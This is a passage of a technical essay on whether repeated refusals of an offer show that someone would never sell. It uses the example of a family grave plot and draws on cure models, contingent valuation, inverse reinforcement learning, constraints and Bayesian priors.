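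Atran and Axelrod put similar questions to political leaders. Musa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When they added substantial American aid to the deal, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He called an apology important but only a beginning, because people had lost houses and land and something had to be done about that. His refusal of the aid sounds absolute, but his answer about the apology suggests that he might have discussed compensation on other terms.

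Israel's negotiations with West Germany in 1951 show how such a change can happen. Israel badly needed money but would not consider any sum for the property of murdered Jews until Germany had publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then acknowledged Jewish suffering in a speech to parliament. Atran and Axelrod consider the speech half-hearted, but it was enough to start a reconciliation, and Germany went on to pay reparations. An observer who knew only of the earlier refusals might have concluded that Israel would never take German money.

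The eleventh buyer could similarly apologise for treating the plot as real estate and promise permanent care for the graves. If Ana then sold for $300,000, her earlier refusals would not have been absolute. If she still refused, he could conclude only that this apology and this promise were not enough at that price.

### From $100 to $10 million

Researchers could test whether moral reasons, anger or brain activity predict refusals of larger sums by recording them at $100, then offering the same people $10,000. If 90% of those who gave moral reasons refused, compared with 40% of the others, a moral reason would be a good predictor of refusal at $10,000. To use it at $10 million, the eleventh buyer would have to assume that the relationship holds at a sum 1,000 times as large. To conclude that Ana would refuse every offer, he would also have to assume that her rule has no exceptions.

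People have refused very large sums in a few real cases. Atran and Axelrod mention the Lakota Sioux, who are poor but have angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars as compensation for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. The Sioux say their claims to the land are claims to their identity as a people. This makes it more believable that Ana would refuse $10 million on similar grounds. But the money would have been shared among many people, and anyone who accepted it would have had to answer to the rest of the tribe, whereas Ana can decide alone.

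## Estimating how many people would never accept

Ana's record can't show whether she has a price, but a researcher could ask how common absolute refusal is among people like her. Suppose the researcher randomly divides 4,000 owners of family grave plots into four equal groups and offers the owners in each group a different price. In this invented example, 40% accept $1,000, 60% accept $10,000, 70% accept $100,000 and 71% accept $1 million.

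The acceptance curve, which plots the share of owners accepting against the offer, rises steeply and then nearly levels off. If anyone who would sell for one sum would also sell for a larger one, the results show only that the share of owners who would refuse every sum is between zero and about 29%.

Even the flattening is uncertain. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the rise between the last two offers runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points. Narrowing it to half a point either side would take about 64,000 people in each group. If the offers were real, the original group offered $1 million would alone cost $710 million. From here on, we assume the four percentages are exact, because the main problem remains even then.

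### Patients who have not relapsed yet

Medical statisticians have the same problem with cancer. Some patients will never relapse and others have not relapsed yet, but both groups are well when a study ends. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces the first model to allow for both groups to J. W. Boag, who studied 121 women with breast cancer in 1949. The survival curve for his patients levels off at about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 48%. It is flat after about 90 months except for one death at 120.6 months. If the study had ended at 100 months, no one could have predicted that death from the curve.

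Boag's model treats the patients as a mixture of two groups. Let c be the share who are cured, and let S₀(t) be the share of the others who are still free of the event, such as relapse or death from the disease, at time t. The share of all patients still free of it is then

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₀(t).

As time passes, S₀(t) falls to zero and S(t) falls to c. For offers, c is the share of people who would never accept. Let R₀(x) be the share of people with a price whose price is above x. The share who refuse an offer of x is

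R(x) = c + (1 − c) × R₀(x).

In the invented survey, R($1 million) is 29%. That fits c = 29% if nobody has a price above $1 million. It also fits c = 20% if 11.25% of the people with a price would want more than $1 million, and c = 0 if 29% of them would.

In 1992, Maller and Zhou set out the condition under which the height of the plateau gives the cured share. Follow-up must be able to last at least as long as the longest time an uncured patient might take to relapse. If it is shorter, the plateau is too high, and a larger sample doesn't correct it. The equivalent condition for offers is that nobody's finite price is above the top offer. If the top offer is $1 million, this means assuming that everyone who refuses it would refuse any sum.

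Two invented populations give the same results for offers up to $1 million. In the first, 29% of people would never accept. In the second, everyone has a price, but 14% have a price between $1 million and $10 million, and 15% have one between $10 million and $100 million.

| Offer | Accept, first population | Accept, second population |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 60% |
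| $100,000 | 70% | 70% |
| $1 million | 71% | 71% |
| $10 million | 71% | 85% |
| $100 million | 71% | 100% |

If the prices up to $1 million are the same in both populations, no survey with offers in that range could tell them apart.

### Testing whether follow-up was long enough

Statisticians have developed several tests of sufficient follow-up. One by Maller and Zhou takes the gap between the last recorded relapse and the end of the study, then counts the relapses in a period of the same length just before the last one. If there were many, relapses seem to have stopped, and the test result is that follow-up was sufficient. If there were few, the quiet period at the end may be chance. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023) reports simulations in which a version of this test indicated sufficient follow-up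 too often.

Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, point out that the original condition is hardly ever realistic, since cancer can return after 20 years. They instead test whether follow-up is "practically" sufficient, meaning that only a small share of uncured patients, such as 1%, would relapse after the study ends. Their test assumes that relapses do not become more frequent over time, and it requires the researcher to choose a time after which a relapse is almost impossible. A low relapse rate at the end of the study is then evidence that few relapses remain, because many could occur before the chosen time only if the rate rose, which the test assumes it does not.

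This worked well for one group of breast cancer patients, whose last recorded relapse or death came at 80 months in a 171-month study. But in a second group of 1,233 patients, followed for up to 347 months, the result depended on the time after which deaths from the cancer were assumed to be negligible. With a tolerance of 2.5%, Yuen and Musta's preferred version of the test supported the claim that follow-up was sufficient when that time was 360 months (p = 0.007), but not when it was 480 months (p = 0.931).

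The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the invented survey. Between $100,000 and $1 million, acceptance rose by one percentage point, or about 1.1 points per million dollars. If prices don't become more common as they get higher, each further million can add at most 1.1 points. So if nobody's price is above $2 million, at least 27.9% would never accept. If prices can go as high as about $27 million, everyone might have a price.

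The limit also depends on whether the researcher measures money in dollars or in tenfold increases. If the researcher assumes that each extra dollar wins over no more people than the one before, up to 10% of people could have a price between $1 million and $10 million. Assuming the same of each tenfold increase means at most 1% could. Either assumption could fail if many people's price is the sum that would let them stop working.

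Doctors can at least choose a cutoff using records of similar patients. Maller and colleagues cite an analysis of American cancer registries in which the follow-up needed to estimate a cured share ranged from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer. Nobody has comparable records of whether people accept offers of up to $100 million for family graves.

Different groups may also need different top offers, since richer owners may hold out for more. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025) extend the test to subgroups of patients. They note that requiring every subgroup to pass separately is too strict to be practical.

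### How the assumed tail determines the answer

A researcher can get an estimate without sufficient follow-up by assuming a formula for the relapse times of uncured patients. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which the cured share can be identifiable. It can be identifiable from the mathematical form of the model, as with several standard formulas, including the Weibull and log-normal distributions, or from the observed data, which requires sufficient follow-up. In the first case, the early part of the curve determines the rest only because the researcher assumed the formula.

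In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) analysed records of 30,743 men with prostate cancer, followed for up to 6.9 years. The survival curve ended at 82.6%, but they estimated the cured share at 76.9% using a Weibull model. The 5.7-point gap is the share of men who, under the model, would die of the cancer later. The researchers concluded that follow-up was insufficient. Under their model, the curve would come within five points of the cured share after another 1.9 years and within half a point after another 13.3. These estimates depend on the Weibull formula holding beyond 6.9 years, which the study cannot check.

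Maller and colleagues describe a correction by Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom for studies that end too soon. It assumes that the number of uncured patients still to relapse eventually falls as a power of time. In the invented survey, raising the offer from $10,000 to $100,000 won over 10% of people, and raising it to $1 million won over another 1%. Applied to price instead of time, the correction continues this pattern with each further tenfold increase, adding 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, which leaves an estimated 28.9% who would never accept.

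One in 30 of the people who had refused $100,000 accepted $1 million. Another researcher might assume that, with each further tenfold increase, one in 30 of those still refusing would accept. The share refusing would then fall towards zero, so everyone would have a price.

| Assumption about prices above $1 million | Refuse $10 million | Never accept |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 29% | 29% |
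| Each tenfold increase wins over a tenth as many people as the last | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Each tenfold increase wins over one in 30 of the remaining refusers | 28.0% | 0% |
| 14% of people have a price from $1 million to $10 million, and 15% from $10 million to $100 million | 15% | 0% |

All four assumptions fit the survey perfectly. The first three give nearly the same prediction for $10 million but imply very different numbers of people who would never accept. A researcher who needs only the prediction can therefore worry less about the far end of the curve, but still has to rule out a cluster of prices just above $1 million, like the one in the last row.

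### When the tail dominates the average

Economists face a similar difficulty in contingent valuation, which uses surveys to estimate what people would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner rivers. Each respondent says whether they would pay a stated amount, called a bid. The average amount people would pay equals the area under the curve that plots the share saying yes against the bid. In what economists call the fat-tail problem, many people still say yes to the highest bid, so part of that area lies at higher amounts that nobody was asked about.

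Suppose, again with invented figures, that 15% of people say yes to the top bid of $200, and that the area up to $200 is $60. Suppose also that beyond $200 the share saying yes is proportional to 1/bidᵏ. For any k above 1, the tail adds

0.15 × 200 / (k − 1) = 30 / (k − 1) dollars.

If k is 2, the tail adds $30 and the average is $90. If k is 1.1, it adds $300 and the average is $360. If k is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Answers up to $200 can't show which k is right. The median is the same for every k because it is below $200.

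People who say yes at any price can considerably raise an estimate of willingness to pay. In *Inferences from stated preference surveys when some respondents do not compare costs*, Leamer and Lustig (2017) report that 65.2% of respondents in a study of Irish landscapes seemed to ignore costs. Allowing for this lowered the estimated willingness to pay for improvements from $163–$221 to $49–$109. Both estimates used the same answers but different models of how people answered.

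A researcher estimating willingness to pay can cap the curve at what each household could afford, but there is no such cap on the price people might demand to sell. In the grave survey, the median price is between $1,000 and $10,000, but the 29% who refused $1 million raise the average to at least $290,000. If even one of them would refuse every sum, the population has no finite average price.

### Mixtures of refusers and traders

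A researcher can also model refusers as a separate group. Leamer and Lustig did this with an American survey about protecting eight threatened marine species, using answers from 11,459 people who each made three choices. Each choice was between two protection plans and the status quo, which cost nothing. In one example, the plans cost a household $60 and $100 a year for ten years.

Leamer and Lustig's model includes traders, who weigh costs against benefits, people who always choose the status quo, and people who follow other fixed rules, such as looking only at the environmental improvements. With five such rules in the model, they estimated that only 23.4% of respondents were traders. This model fitted the data much better than one in which everyone trades. But both the estimated share of traders and their estimated willingness to pay varied considerably with the rules included, and Leamer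 and Lustig say they did not try to include every likely rule.

Someone who chose the status quo three times could belong to the group that always chooses it, or could be a trader who thought the plans too expensive. The model divides these people between the groups partly by assuming that traders' values for each species follow a normal distribution, which has few extreme values. If extreme values are more common than that, the model may count some traders as people who would never pay. A similar model of grave owners would count too many absolute refusers if it assumed too few very high prices.

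### Which people would never accept

Even an accurate estimate of the share would not identify the people in it. Amico and Van Keilegom illustrate this with a simulation of 300 patients, in which 32% are cured and another 8% are uncured but have not relapsed when observation ends. Their relapse records do not distinguish the 96 cured patients from the 24 uncured ones.

Suppose the researcher somehow knew that exactly 20% of grave owners would never sell. Of the 290 people who refused $1 million, about 200 would then be absolute refusers and the other 90 would sell at some higher price, but the researcher couldn't tell the two groups apart because all 290 gave the same answer.

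If instead nobody had a price above $1 million, all 290 would be absolute refusers. The 400 people who refused $10,000 would still be a mix of about 290 absolute refusers and 110 people with a price between $10,000 and $1 million. The researcher could find out which were which by offering all 400 of them $1 million, which would cost about $110 million.

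## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from refusals

A researcher studying a whole cemetery can report a range of prices for the group without settling on a price for each owner. The software agent that holds Ana's letters has to answer the eleventh buyer for her, so it needs an estimate of what the plot is worth to her. Engineers usually get such estimates by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function supplied by a programmer and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward.

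Rawat and Rust trace inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application that they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Trip records contain many trade-offs in both directions because travellers choose among all sorts of roads, whereas Ana's record contains only one choice, repeated ten times.

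### Choosing better options more often

An IRL program needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. If it assumes that people always take a best option, it can explain anything by giving every outcome a reward of zero, because then every option is a best option. Many modern programs avoid this by assuming that people are soft-optimal, which means that they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

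e^(Q/σ),

where Q is the option's total value, including what it leads to later, and σ is the amount of noise in the person's choices.

Economists use the same formula under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions fit any record of choices equally well, although they explain the noise differently. In the economists' version, a person always does what she most wants at that moment, but her wants vary in ways the observer cannot see. In the IRL version, she gets some reward from varying her choices. If Ana accepted one offer in 1,000, then under the economists' version she preferred the money that day. Someone else might call it a slip, and her choices would not show which explanation was right.

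### Potential shaping

Even unlimited data from a soft-optimal person do not fully determine the person's reward function. Ng and two colleagues showed in 1999 that potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and Cao and colleagues (2021) in the IRL literature, with proving that reward functions leading to the same soft-optimal behaviour differ only by potential shaping. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how actions lead to new situations and how much the person discounts the future. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results from finite lists of situations and actions to continuous ones, such as sums of money.

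To shape a reward function, choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s. Then replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in situation s with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (average Φ of the next situation),

where γ is the discount factor, the value today of one point of reward next year. Over a sequence of years, each year's subtraction cancels the next year's addition. Only the first Φ is left, and Ana cannot change that one because it depends on where she starts.

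Suppose a buyer offers Ana $100,000 every year, γ is 0.9, a sale is worth one point, as in the agent's reward function from the first section, and each year with the plot is worth 0.2 points. Keeping the plot for ever is then worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9), or 2 points, so she keeps it. If Φ is −2 while she owns the plot and 0 afterwards, the reward for a year of keeping it becomes 0.2 − 2 + 1.8, or 0, and the reward for selling becomes 1 − 2, or −1.

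Under the first reward function, Ana enjoys her plot and would also enjoy the money. Under the second, she gets nothing from the plot and selling hurts her. Keeping the plot is one point better than selling it under both functions, so no record of her choices in this cemetery could show which function is right.

The difference matters if her circumstances change. Suppose the cemetery announces that it will take back every plot at the end of the year without payment. Under the first reward function, Ana should sell, because the money is worth 1 point and a last year with the plot is worth 0.2. Under the second, she should refuse, because selling still loses her a point and keeping the plot loses her nothing. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that imply the same choices in one environment can imply different choices once actions have different consequences.

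Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action in each situation. Kang describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong value can fit the observed choices perfectly and still make bad predictions about new circumstances. Ana's case supports their warning, since setting the reward for keeping the plot to zero selects the second reward function, and the agent would then turn down the money in the cemetery that is about to close.

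Adversarial IRL is meant to learn the right version from the data instead. Kang finds that it can do so only under four conditions, one of which is that rewards depend on a person's situation and not on her action. Such a reward function could give Ana points for having the plot, but it could not deduct any for the act of selling it. It would therefore leave out protected values if, as Baron and Spranca think, they are rules about actions.

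The eleventh buyer is stuck because the 2 points for the plot were a guess, not because of the choice between the two reward functions. If his $10 million is worth 100 points, selling beats keeping by 98 points under both functions, so Ana should sell in either case.

### Options that a person never takes

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish potential shaping from the ambiguity that matters here. Their example is a single choice between two options worth 0 and 2 points, which we can treat as selling and keeping. If Ana is soft-optimal with one point of noise, she sells 12% of the time. An observer with unlimited data can recover the 2-point gap from that rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2.

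They then change the formula for the noise to one that lets a probability reach zero. With the same rewards, Ana now never sells, and the observer can conclude only that keeping is worth at least one point more than selling. The gap might be 2 points or 2 million, because lowering the reward for selling by any amount would not change what she does. Their general theorem shows that the reward for any action a person never takes can likewise be lowered without limit and the person's behavior will stay the same.

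Potential shaping cannot produce this ambiguity. When a single choice doesn't affect later ones, potential shaping adds the same number to both options, so it doesn't change the size of the gap between them, which is what the eleventh buyer wants to know.

The soft-optimal model therefore identifies the gap by assuming that everyone has some chance of choosing each available option. We can't tell from Ana's letters whether that assumption is true. Someone who never sells would always refuse ten offers in a row, but someone who sells 12% of the time would also do so about 28% of the time.

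### What 3,000 refusals would show

Suppose the soft-optimal model is right and Ana has refused $100,000 not ten times but 3,000 times. Let g be the value of keeping the plot minus the value of selling it for $100,000. Her probability of accepting is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(g/σ)), so g/σ = ln((1 − p) / p).

If she accepts each offer with probability p, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is at least 5% only if p is about 0.001 or less, so 0.001 is the 95% upper bound on p. The formula then gives a gap of at least 6.9 units of noise.

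To turn this into a price, we need to know how many dollars a unit of noise is worth. We can't learn this from the refusals, because the formula contains only the ratio g/σ. For the last column of the table, we assume that a unit is worth $10,000 and that every dollar is worth the same to her.

| Refusals of $100,000 | Upper bound on the chance of accepting | Smallest gap in units of noise | Lower limit on her price |
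|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 | $111,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.5 | $135,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 | $169,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 13.8 | $238,000 |

The limit is above $100,000 because a soft-optimal person makes more mistakes when the two options are close in value. Each tenfold increase in the number of refusals raises the limit by only about $23,000, so raising it to $1 million would take about 4 × 10³⁹ refusals. But a single refusal of $1 million would raise it to about $971,000.

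The smallest gap stays finite after any finite number of refusals, but the best-fitting gap is infinite from the first refusal onwards, because every increase in g makes the record a little more probable. A program that only maximises fit will therefore keep raising g until something stops it, which in practice is the learner's prior.

More data also help less than the general guarantees suggest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded choice sequences. But they scale each error by how strongly it affects the fit. In Ana's choice, with σ set to 1, the scaling factor is p(1 − p). If she accepts one offer in a million, misjudging the gap by 10 units counts as a squared error of only about 100 × 0.000001, or 0.0001, so a learner can satisfy the guarantee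 and still be badly wrong about her price.

A strict absolute refuser, who never sells even by accident, does not fit the soft-optimal model, because with finite rewards the model assigns every option some chance of being chosen. An engineer who uses this model therefore assumes, before reading any of the letters, that Ana will eventually say yes to $100,000 if enough people ask.

### A penalty or a constraint

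The agent could instead represent Ana's refusals as a constraint, which rules out an action no matter how large the gain. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is the version of IRL that infers constraints from behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to compare constraints with penalties, which are finite deductions from reward.

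A traveller can take a short path worth 10 points, which passes through a certain place, or a longer path worth 9, which avoids it. The traveller always takes the longer path. One learner concludes that the place is forbidden. Another deducts more than one point for going there, say 1.5, which reduces the short path's value to 8.5. Both learners then take the longer path, as the traveller does.

If the longer path's value drops to 8 points, the first learner still takes it, but the second switches to the short path, which is worth 8.5 to it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint keeps the learner away from the place whatever the rewards are, while a penalty might not.

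If $100,000 is worth one point, a penalty of 1.5 points for selling reproduces Ana's ten refusals, and so does a constraint against selling. If the offer rises to $10 million, an agent with the penalty sells for a net gain of 98.5 points, while an agent with the constraint still refuses.

Both learners copied the traveller perfectly, so his journeys don't show which one is right, and the constraint is not the safer reading of the evidence. If the place on the short path is a toll booth, he would probably go through it once the alternative got bad enough, but he probably wouldn't if it is a school playground.

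Attributing the refusals to a constraint also doesn't settle what the constraint forbids. Liu and colleagues point out that different constraints can explain the same behaviour, even when the learner already knows the rewards, as most of these methods assume. A common remedy is to choose the smallest set of forbidden actions that explains the behaviour. Suppose the agent treats each size of offer as a separate situation. The smallest constraint that explains Ana's letters is then "do not sell for $100,000", and the agent would be free to sell for $10 million. To refuse the larger offer, it would need the broader constraint "do not sell", which her letters don't support any better.

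In many of these models, a constraint is also looser than a ban, because it only limits how often something happens on average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a choice between options worth 0 and 2 points, with a rule that the person may take the better option at most 75% of the time. The rule lowers how often she takes it from 88% to exactly 75%. A learner that isn't given the rule will infer a gap of 1.1 points instead of 2. In effect, it has found a 0.9-point penalty on the better option that would produce the same choices as the rule.

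For a broad class of models, a penalty can provably reproduce the effect of a constraint, so a learner can often ignore constraints without losing accuracy in the original environment. But if someone lifts the rule, the learner will predict that the person still takes the better option 75% of the time, when she will actually take it 88% of the time. A total ban is harder to imitate, because no finite penalty reduces a soft-optimal person's chance of selling to zero. Even then, a large enough penalty will match any finite record of choices.

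Ana might likewise want the $100,000 and refuse only because her priest has told her that nobody may sell a grave. A learner that uses penalties will infer that she values the plot more than the money. If the priest changes his mind, she will sell at once, but the learner will predict that she still refuses.

Despite these problems, engineers have a practical reason to prefer penalties. Inferring a constraint means repeatedly solving one optimisation problem inside another. According to Liu and colleagues, Hugessen and colleagues made the learning more stable in 2024 by folding the constraint into the reward, but doing so makes the result harder to carry over to new environments.

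Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learner's reward function must match the true one up to an added constant if it is to give the right behaviour under any small change in the consequences of actions and any limits on the constraints. Potential shaping leaves more than a constant undetermined whenever there is more than one situation, so a learner that allows every possible reward function cannot meet this requirement. A learner can meet it if its designers restrict the rewards enough, for example to a weighted sum of a few known features that cannot reproduce potential shaping or the penalty for breaking a constraint, but the designers must then be right about the features. These results also assume that the person takes every action at least occasionally, which Ana has not done.

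### The same refusals from different wants

So far we have assumed that Ana tends to choose what is better by her own standards. But someone who wants something quite different from what Ana's choices suggest could make the same refusals. The second column of the table gives what the plot is worth to Ana when she thinks clearly and knows the facts.

| How Ana chooses | Worth of the plot to her | Answer to $100,000 | Answer to $10 million | Would she be better off selling for $10 million? |
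|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the option she values more | $50 million | No | No | No |
| She is averse to selling and asks five times what a thing is worth to her | $50,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| She wrongly believes that the buyer would dig up the graves, which she would not allow for $10 million | $50,000 | No | No | Yes |
| She follows a rule of turning down all property buyers | $50,000 | No | No | Yes |

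A learner that assumes the first row will conclude that the plot is worth more than $100,000 to her, but in the other three rows it is worth $50,000.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in 2018. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Ana's letters would be the same if she gained a point by refusing and her planner always chose the best option, if she lost a point by refusing and her planner always chose the worst option, or if her planner refused whatever the rewards were. In the second case, every refusal is the opposite of what she wants.

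Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because these strange pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. The learner needs an assumption about how rational people are, such as the soft-optimal model, and it cannot infer that assumption from behaviour alone. If Ana instead chose worse options more often than better ones, the same 3,000 refusals would imply that selling was better for her by at least 6.9 units.

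People understand each other anyway, and nobody reading Ana's letters would think that she always does the opposite of what she wants. It is reasonable to assume that she doesn't, and this rules out the second pair. The assumption helps much less in telling the rows of the table apart, because each row describes a fairly ordinary person. To tell them apart, the learner would need to know what Ana believes about the buyer, or whether she reads her post.

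Information of that kind can help a great deal. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players in which the researchers could treat the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game. They could then use the players' choices of where to serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. Likewise, someone who knew Ana's beliefs could learn more about her wants, but her letters alone are not enough to infer either.

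### Predicting choices in a new situation

The eleventh buyer may not care what Ana wants as long as he can predict her answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can achieve this more modest aim. The observer has seen an AI system's decisions and their results in one environment and tries to predict which decisions it might make in another. The system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best.

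The main example from Bellot and colleagues is a system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients' health and blood pressure. Doctors want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree with everything the observer has seen but favour different treatments for these new patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system might rate the second treatment anywhere from 0.4 worse than the first to 0.8 better, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

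They also give an exact condition for ruling a decision out, which depends partly on how often the new circumstances occurred in the old data. If a researcher applied it to an offer of $10 million, the result would fall to −1, the value for complete ignorance, as offers of that size became rarer in the record. An observer who knows that something will change but not how cannot rule out any decision.

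The bounds that Bellot and colleagues derive assume that the observer can see how well each decision turned out for the system, and that the system tried every decision at least occasionally. Ana's case meets neither assumption, because nobody has measured what she gains by keeping the plot and she has never sold it. The bounds get wider if the system may be pursuing something other than what the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, there are no bounds.

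Observing someone in several environments can narrow the possibilities, and Bellot and colleagues prove that it tightens their bounds. Rawat and Rust report a stronger result by Cao and colleagues for soft-optimal people. Observing them in two environments can be enough to identify the whole reward function up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two.

The two reward functions predict identical choices in the ordinary cemetery but different choices in the cemetery that is about to close. With one point of noise, Ana would sell in the closing cemetery 69% of the time under the first reward function and 27% under the second. Enough observations from both cemeteries would therefore show which function is right.

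A second environment helps the observer estimate Ana's price only if she sometimes sells in it. If she refuses every offer in both cemeteries, he only gets a second lower limit on her price. Varying the offer is more direct. Suppose Ana answers many hypothetical offers and accepts 10% of those at $200,000 and half of those at $250,000. If every dollar is worth the same to her, her price is $250,000, because she finds selling and refusing equally good at that offer. The natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is 2.2, so the $50,000 between the two offers is 2.2 units of noise, and each unit is worth about $23,000. At that noise level, she would accept $100,000 about once in 700 tries, which is why ten refusals at that price looked so much like a rule.

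## How a learner's prior sets its answer to unseen offers

Ana's letters mention only $100,000, but a learner that reads them will still give an answer for $10 million. That answer has to come from its prior, which includes the form of its model and how engineers train it, as well as any stated probabilities. Several learners can therefore fit the same ten refusals equally well and give different answers for the eleventh buyer.

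### Spreading probability over possible prices

The first learner assumes that Ana has a price and never makes mistakes. Before it reads the letters, it puts the chance that her price is above m dollars at 10,000/m, for any m of at least 10,000. For example, it gives a 10% chance that her price is above $100,000 and a 0.1% chance that it is above $10 million.

Her refusals rule out every price up to $100,000. The learner's prior gave 10% probability to prices above $100,000 and 0.1% to prices above $10 million, so the chance that she refuses $10 million is now 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. The learner predicts with 99% confidence that she would sell at $10 million.

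A second learner gives absolute refusal a probability of 20% and spreads the other 80% over prices in the same way as the first. Prices above $100,000 start with 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, so the possibilities consistent with the observed refusals start with a total of 28%. After those refusals, the probability of absolute refusal is 0.2 / 0.28, or 71%. Prices between $100,000 and $10 million started with 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.001), or 7.92%, so the chance of a sale at $10 million is 0.0792 / 0.28, or 28%.

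A third learner is as sure as the first that Ana has a price, but it considers huge prices much more likely. It puts the chance of a price above m at (10,000/m)^0.1. After the refusals, the chance of a price above $10 million is (100,000 / 10,000,000)^0.1, or 63%, so the chance of a sale at $10 million is 37%. The last row of the table combines this slowly falling tail with a 20% prior for absolute refusal.

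| Prior probability of absolute refusal | Chance that a finite price is above m | Absolute refusal after the ten letters | Chance of a sale at $10 million | Absolute refusal if she also refuses $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000/m | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 20% | 10,000/m | 71% | 28% | 99.6% |
| 0% | (10,000/m)^0.1 | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 20% | (10,000/m)^0.1 | 24% | 28% | 33% |

The refusals are evidence for absolute refusal in both rows that allow it, but the strength of that evidence depends on the tail of the prior. Someone with no price is certain to refuse $100,000. Under the fast-falling tail, someone with a price has a 10% chance of refusing it, so the refusal multiplies the odds of absolute refusal by 10. That chance is 79% under the slow-falling tail, so the refusal multiplies the odds by only 1.26.

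The two learners that start at 20% give the eleventh buyer the same forecast, but one assigns most of its probability to Ana having no price she would accept, and the other to her having a very high one. They would draw very different conclusions from a refusal of $10 million.

Learners that start with a 0% chance that Ana has no price can never conclude that she has none, however many offers she refuses. If she turned down $10 million, the first learner would move its middle estimate of her price to $20 million. But the third learner's prior comes close to allowing for absolute refusal, because it gives a 10% chance to prices above $100 trillion. That is roughly a year's output of the world economy, and nobody could pay Ana that much.

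### Fitting one number for the plot

Many learners look for a single best value instead of keeping a probability for every price. Suppose the agent scores accepting m dollars at m/100,000 − c, where c is the worth of the plot in points, and uses the soft-optimal model with one point of noise. The probability that Ana refuses $100,000 is then

1 / (1 + e^(1 − c)).

As with the gap g earlier, no finite c fits Ana's ten refusals best. Statisticians call this problem separation. It arises in logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no answers, when some weighted sum of the inputs perfectly divides the yeses from the noes. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) gives the example of a medical study in which everyone with an infection is over 25 and everyone without one is under 25. A steeper effect of age always fits those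 data better. *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) shows that finite best-fitting weights exist only when the data have no such division, and a record with only one kind of answer, like Ana's, always has one.

An infinite c would mean that Ana had no chance of accepting any of the ten offers. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) describes such estimates as implying that no data could occur except the data that did, and adds that "the sample is not the population". The best c would stay infinite until Ana accepted an offer, however many more she refused. If she accepted an eleventh offer of $100,000, the best c would be 1 + ln 10, or about 3.3, which implies a price of about $330,000.

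Without an acceptance, engineers usually add a term that makes large values of c costly, which they call regularisation. A common choice is λc²/2, where λ sets the strength. The program then chooses the c that minimises

10 × ln(1 + e^(1 − c)) + λc²/2.

At the minimum, the upward push from the ten refusals balances the downward pull of the regularisation:

10 / (1 + e^(c − 1)) = λc.

| λ | c | Inferred price |
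|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | $224,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.10 | $610,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10.2 | $1.02 million |

Making the regularisation 10,000 times weaker raises the price less than fivefold, and all three learners predict with near certainty that Ana will sell for $10 million. An engineer would have to deliberately set λ below about 10⁻⁴⁴ to make this kind of learner predict a refusal.

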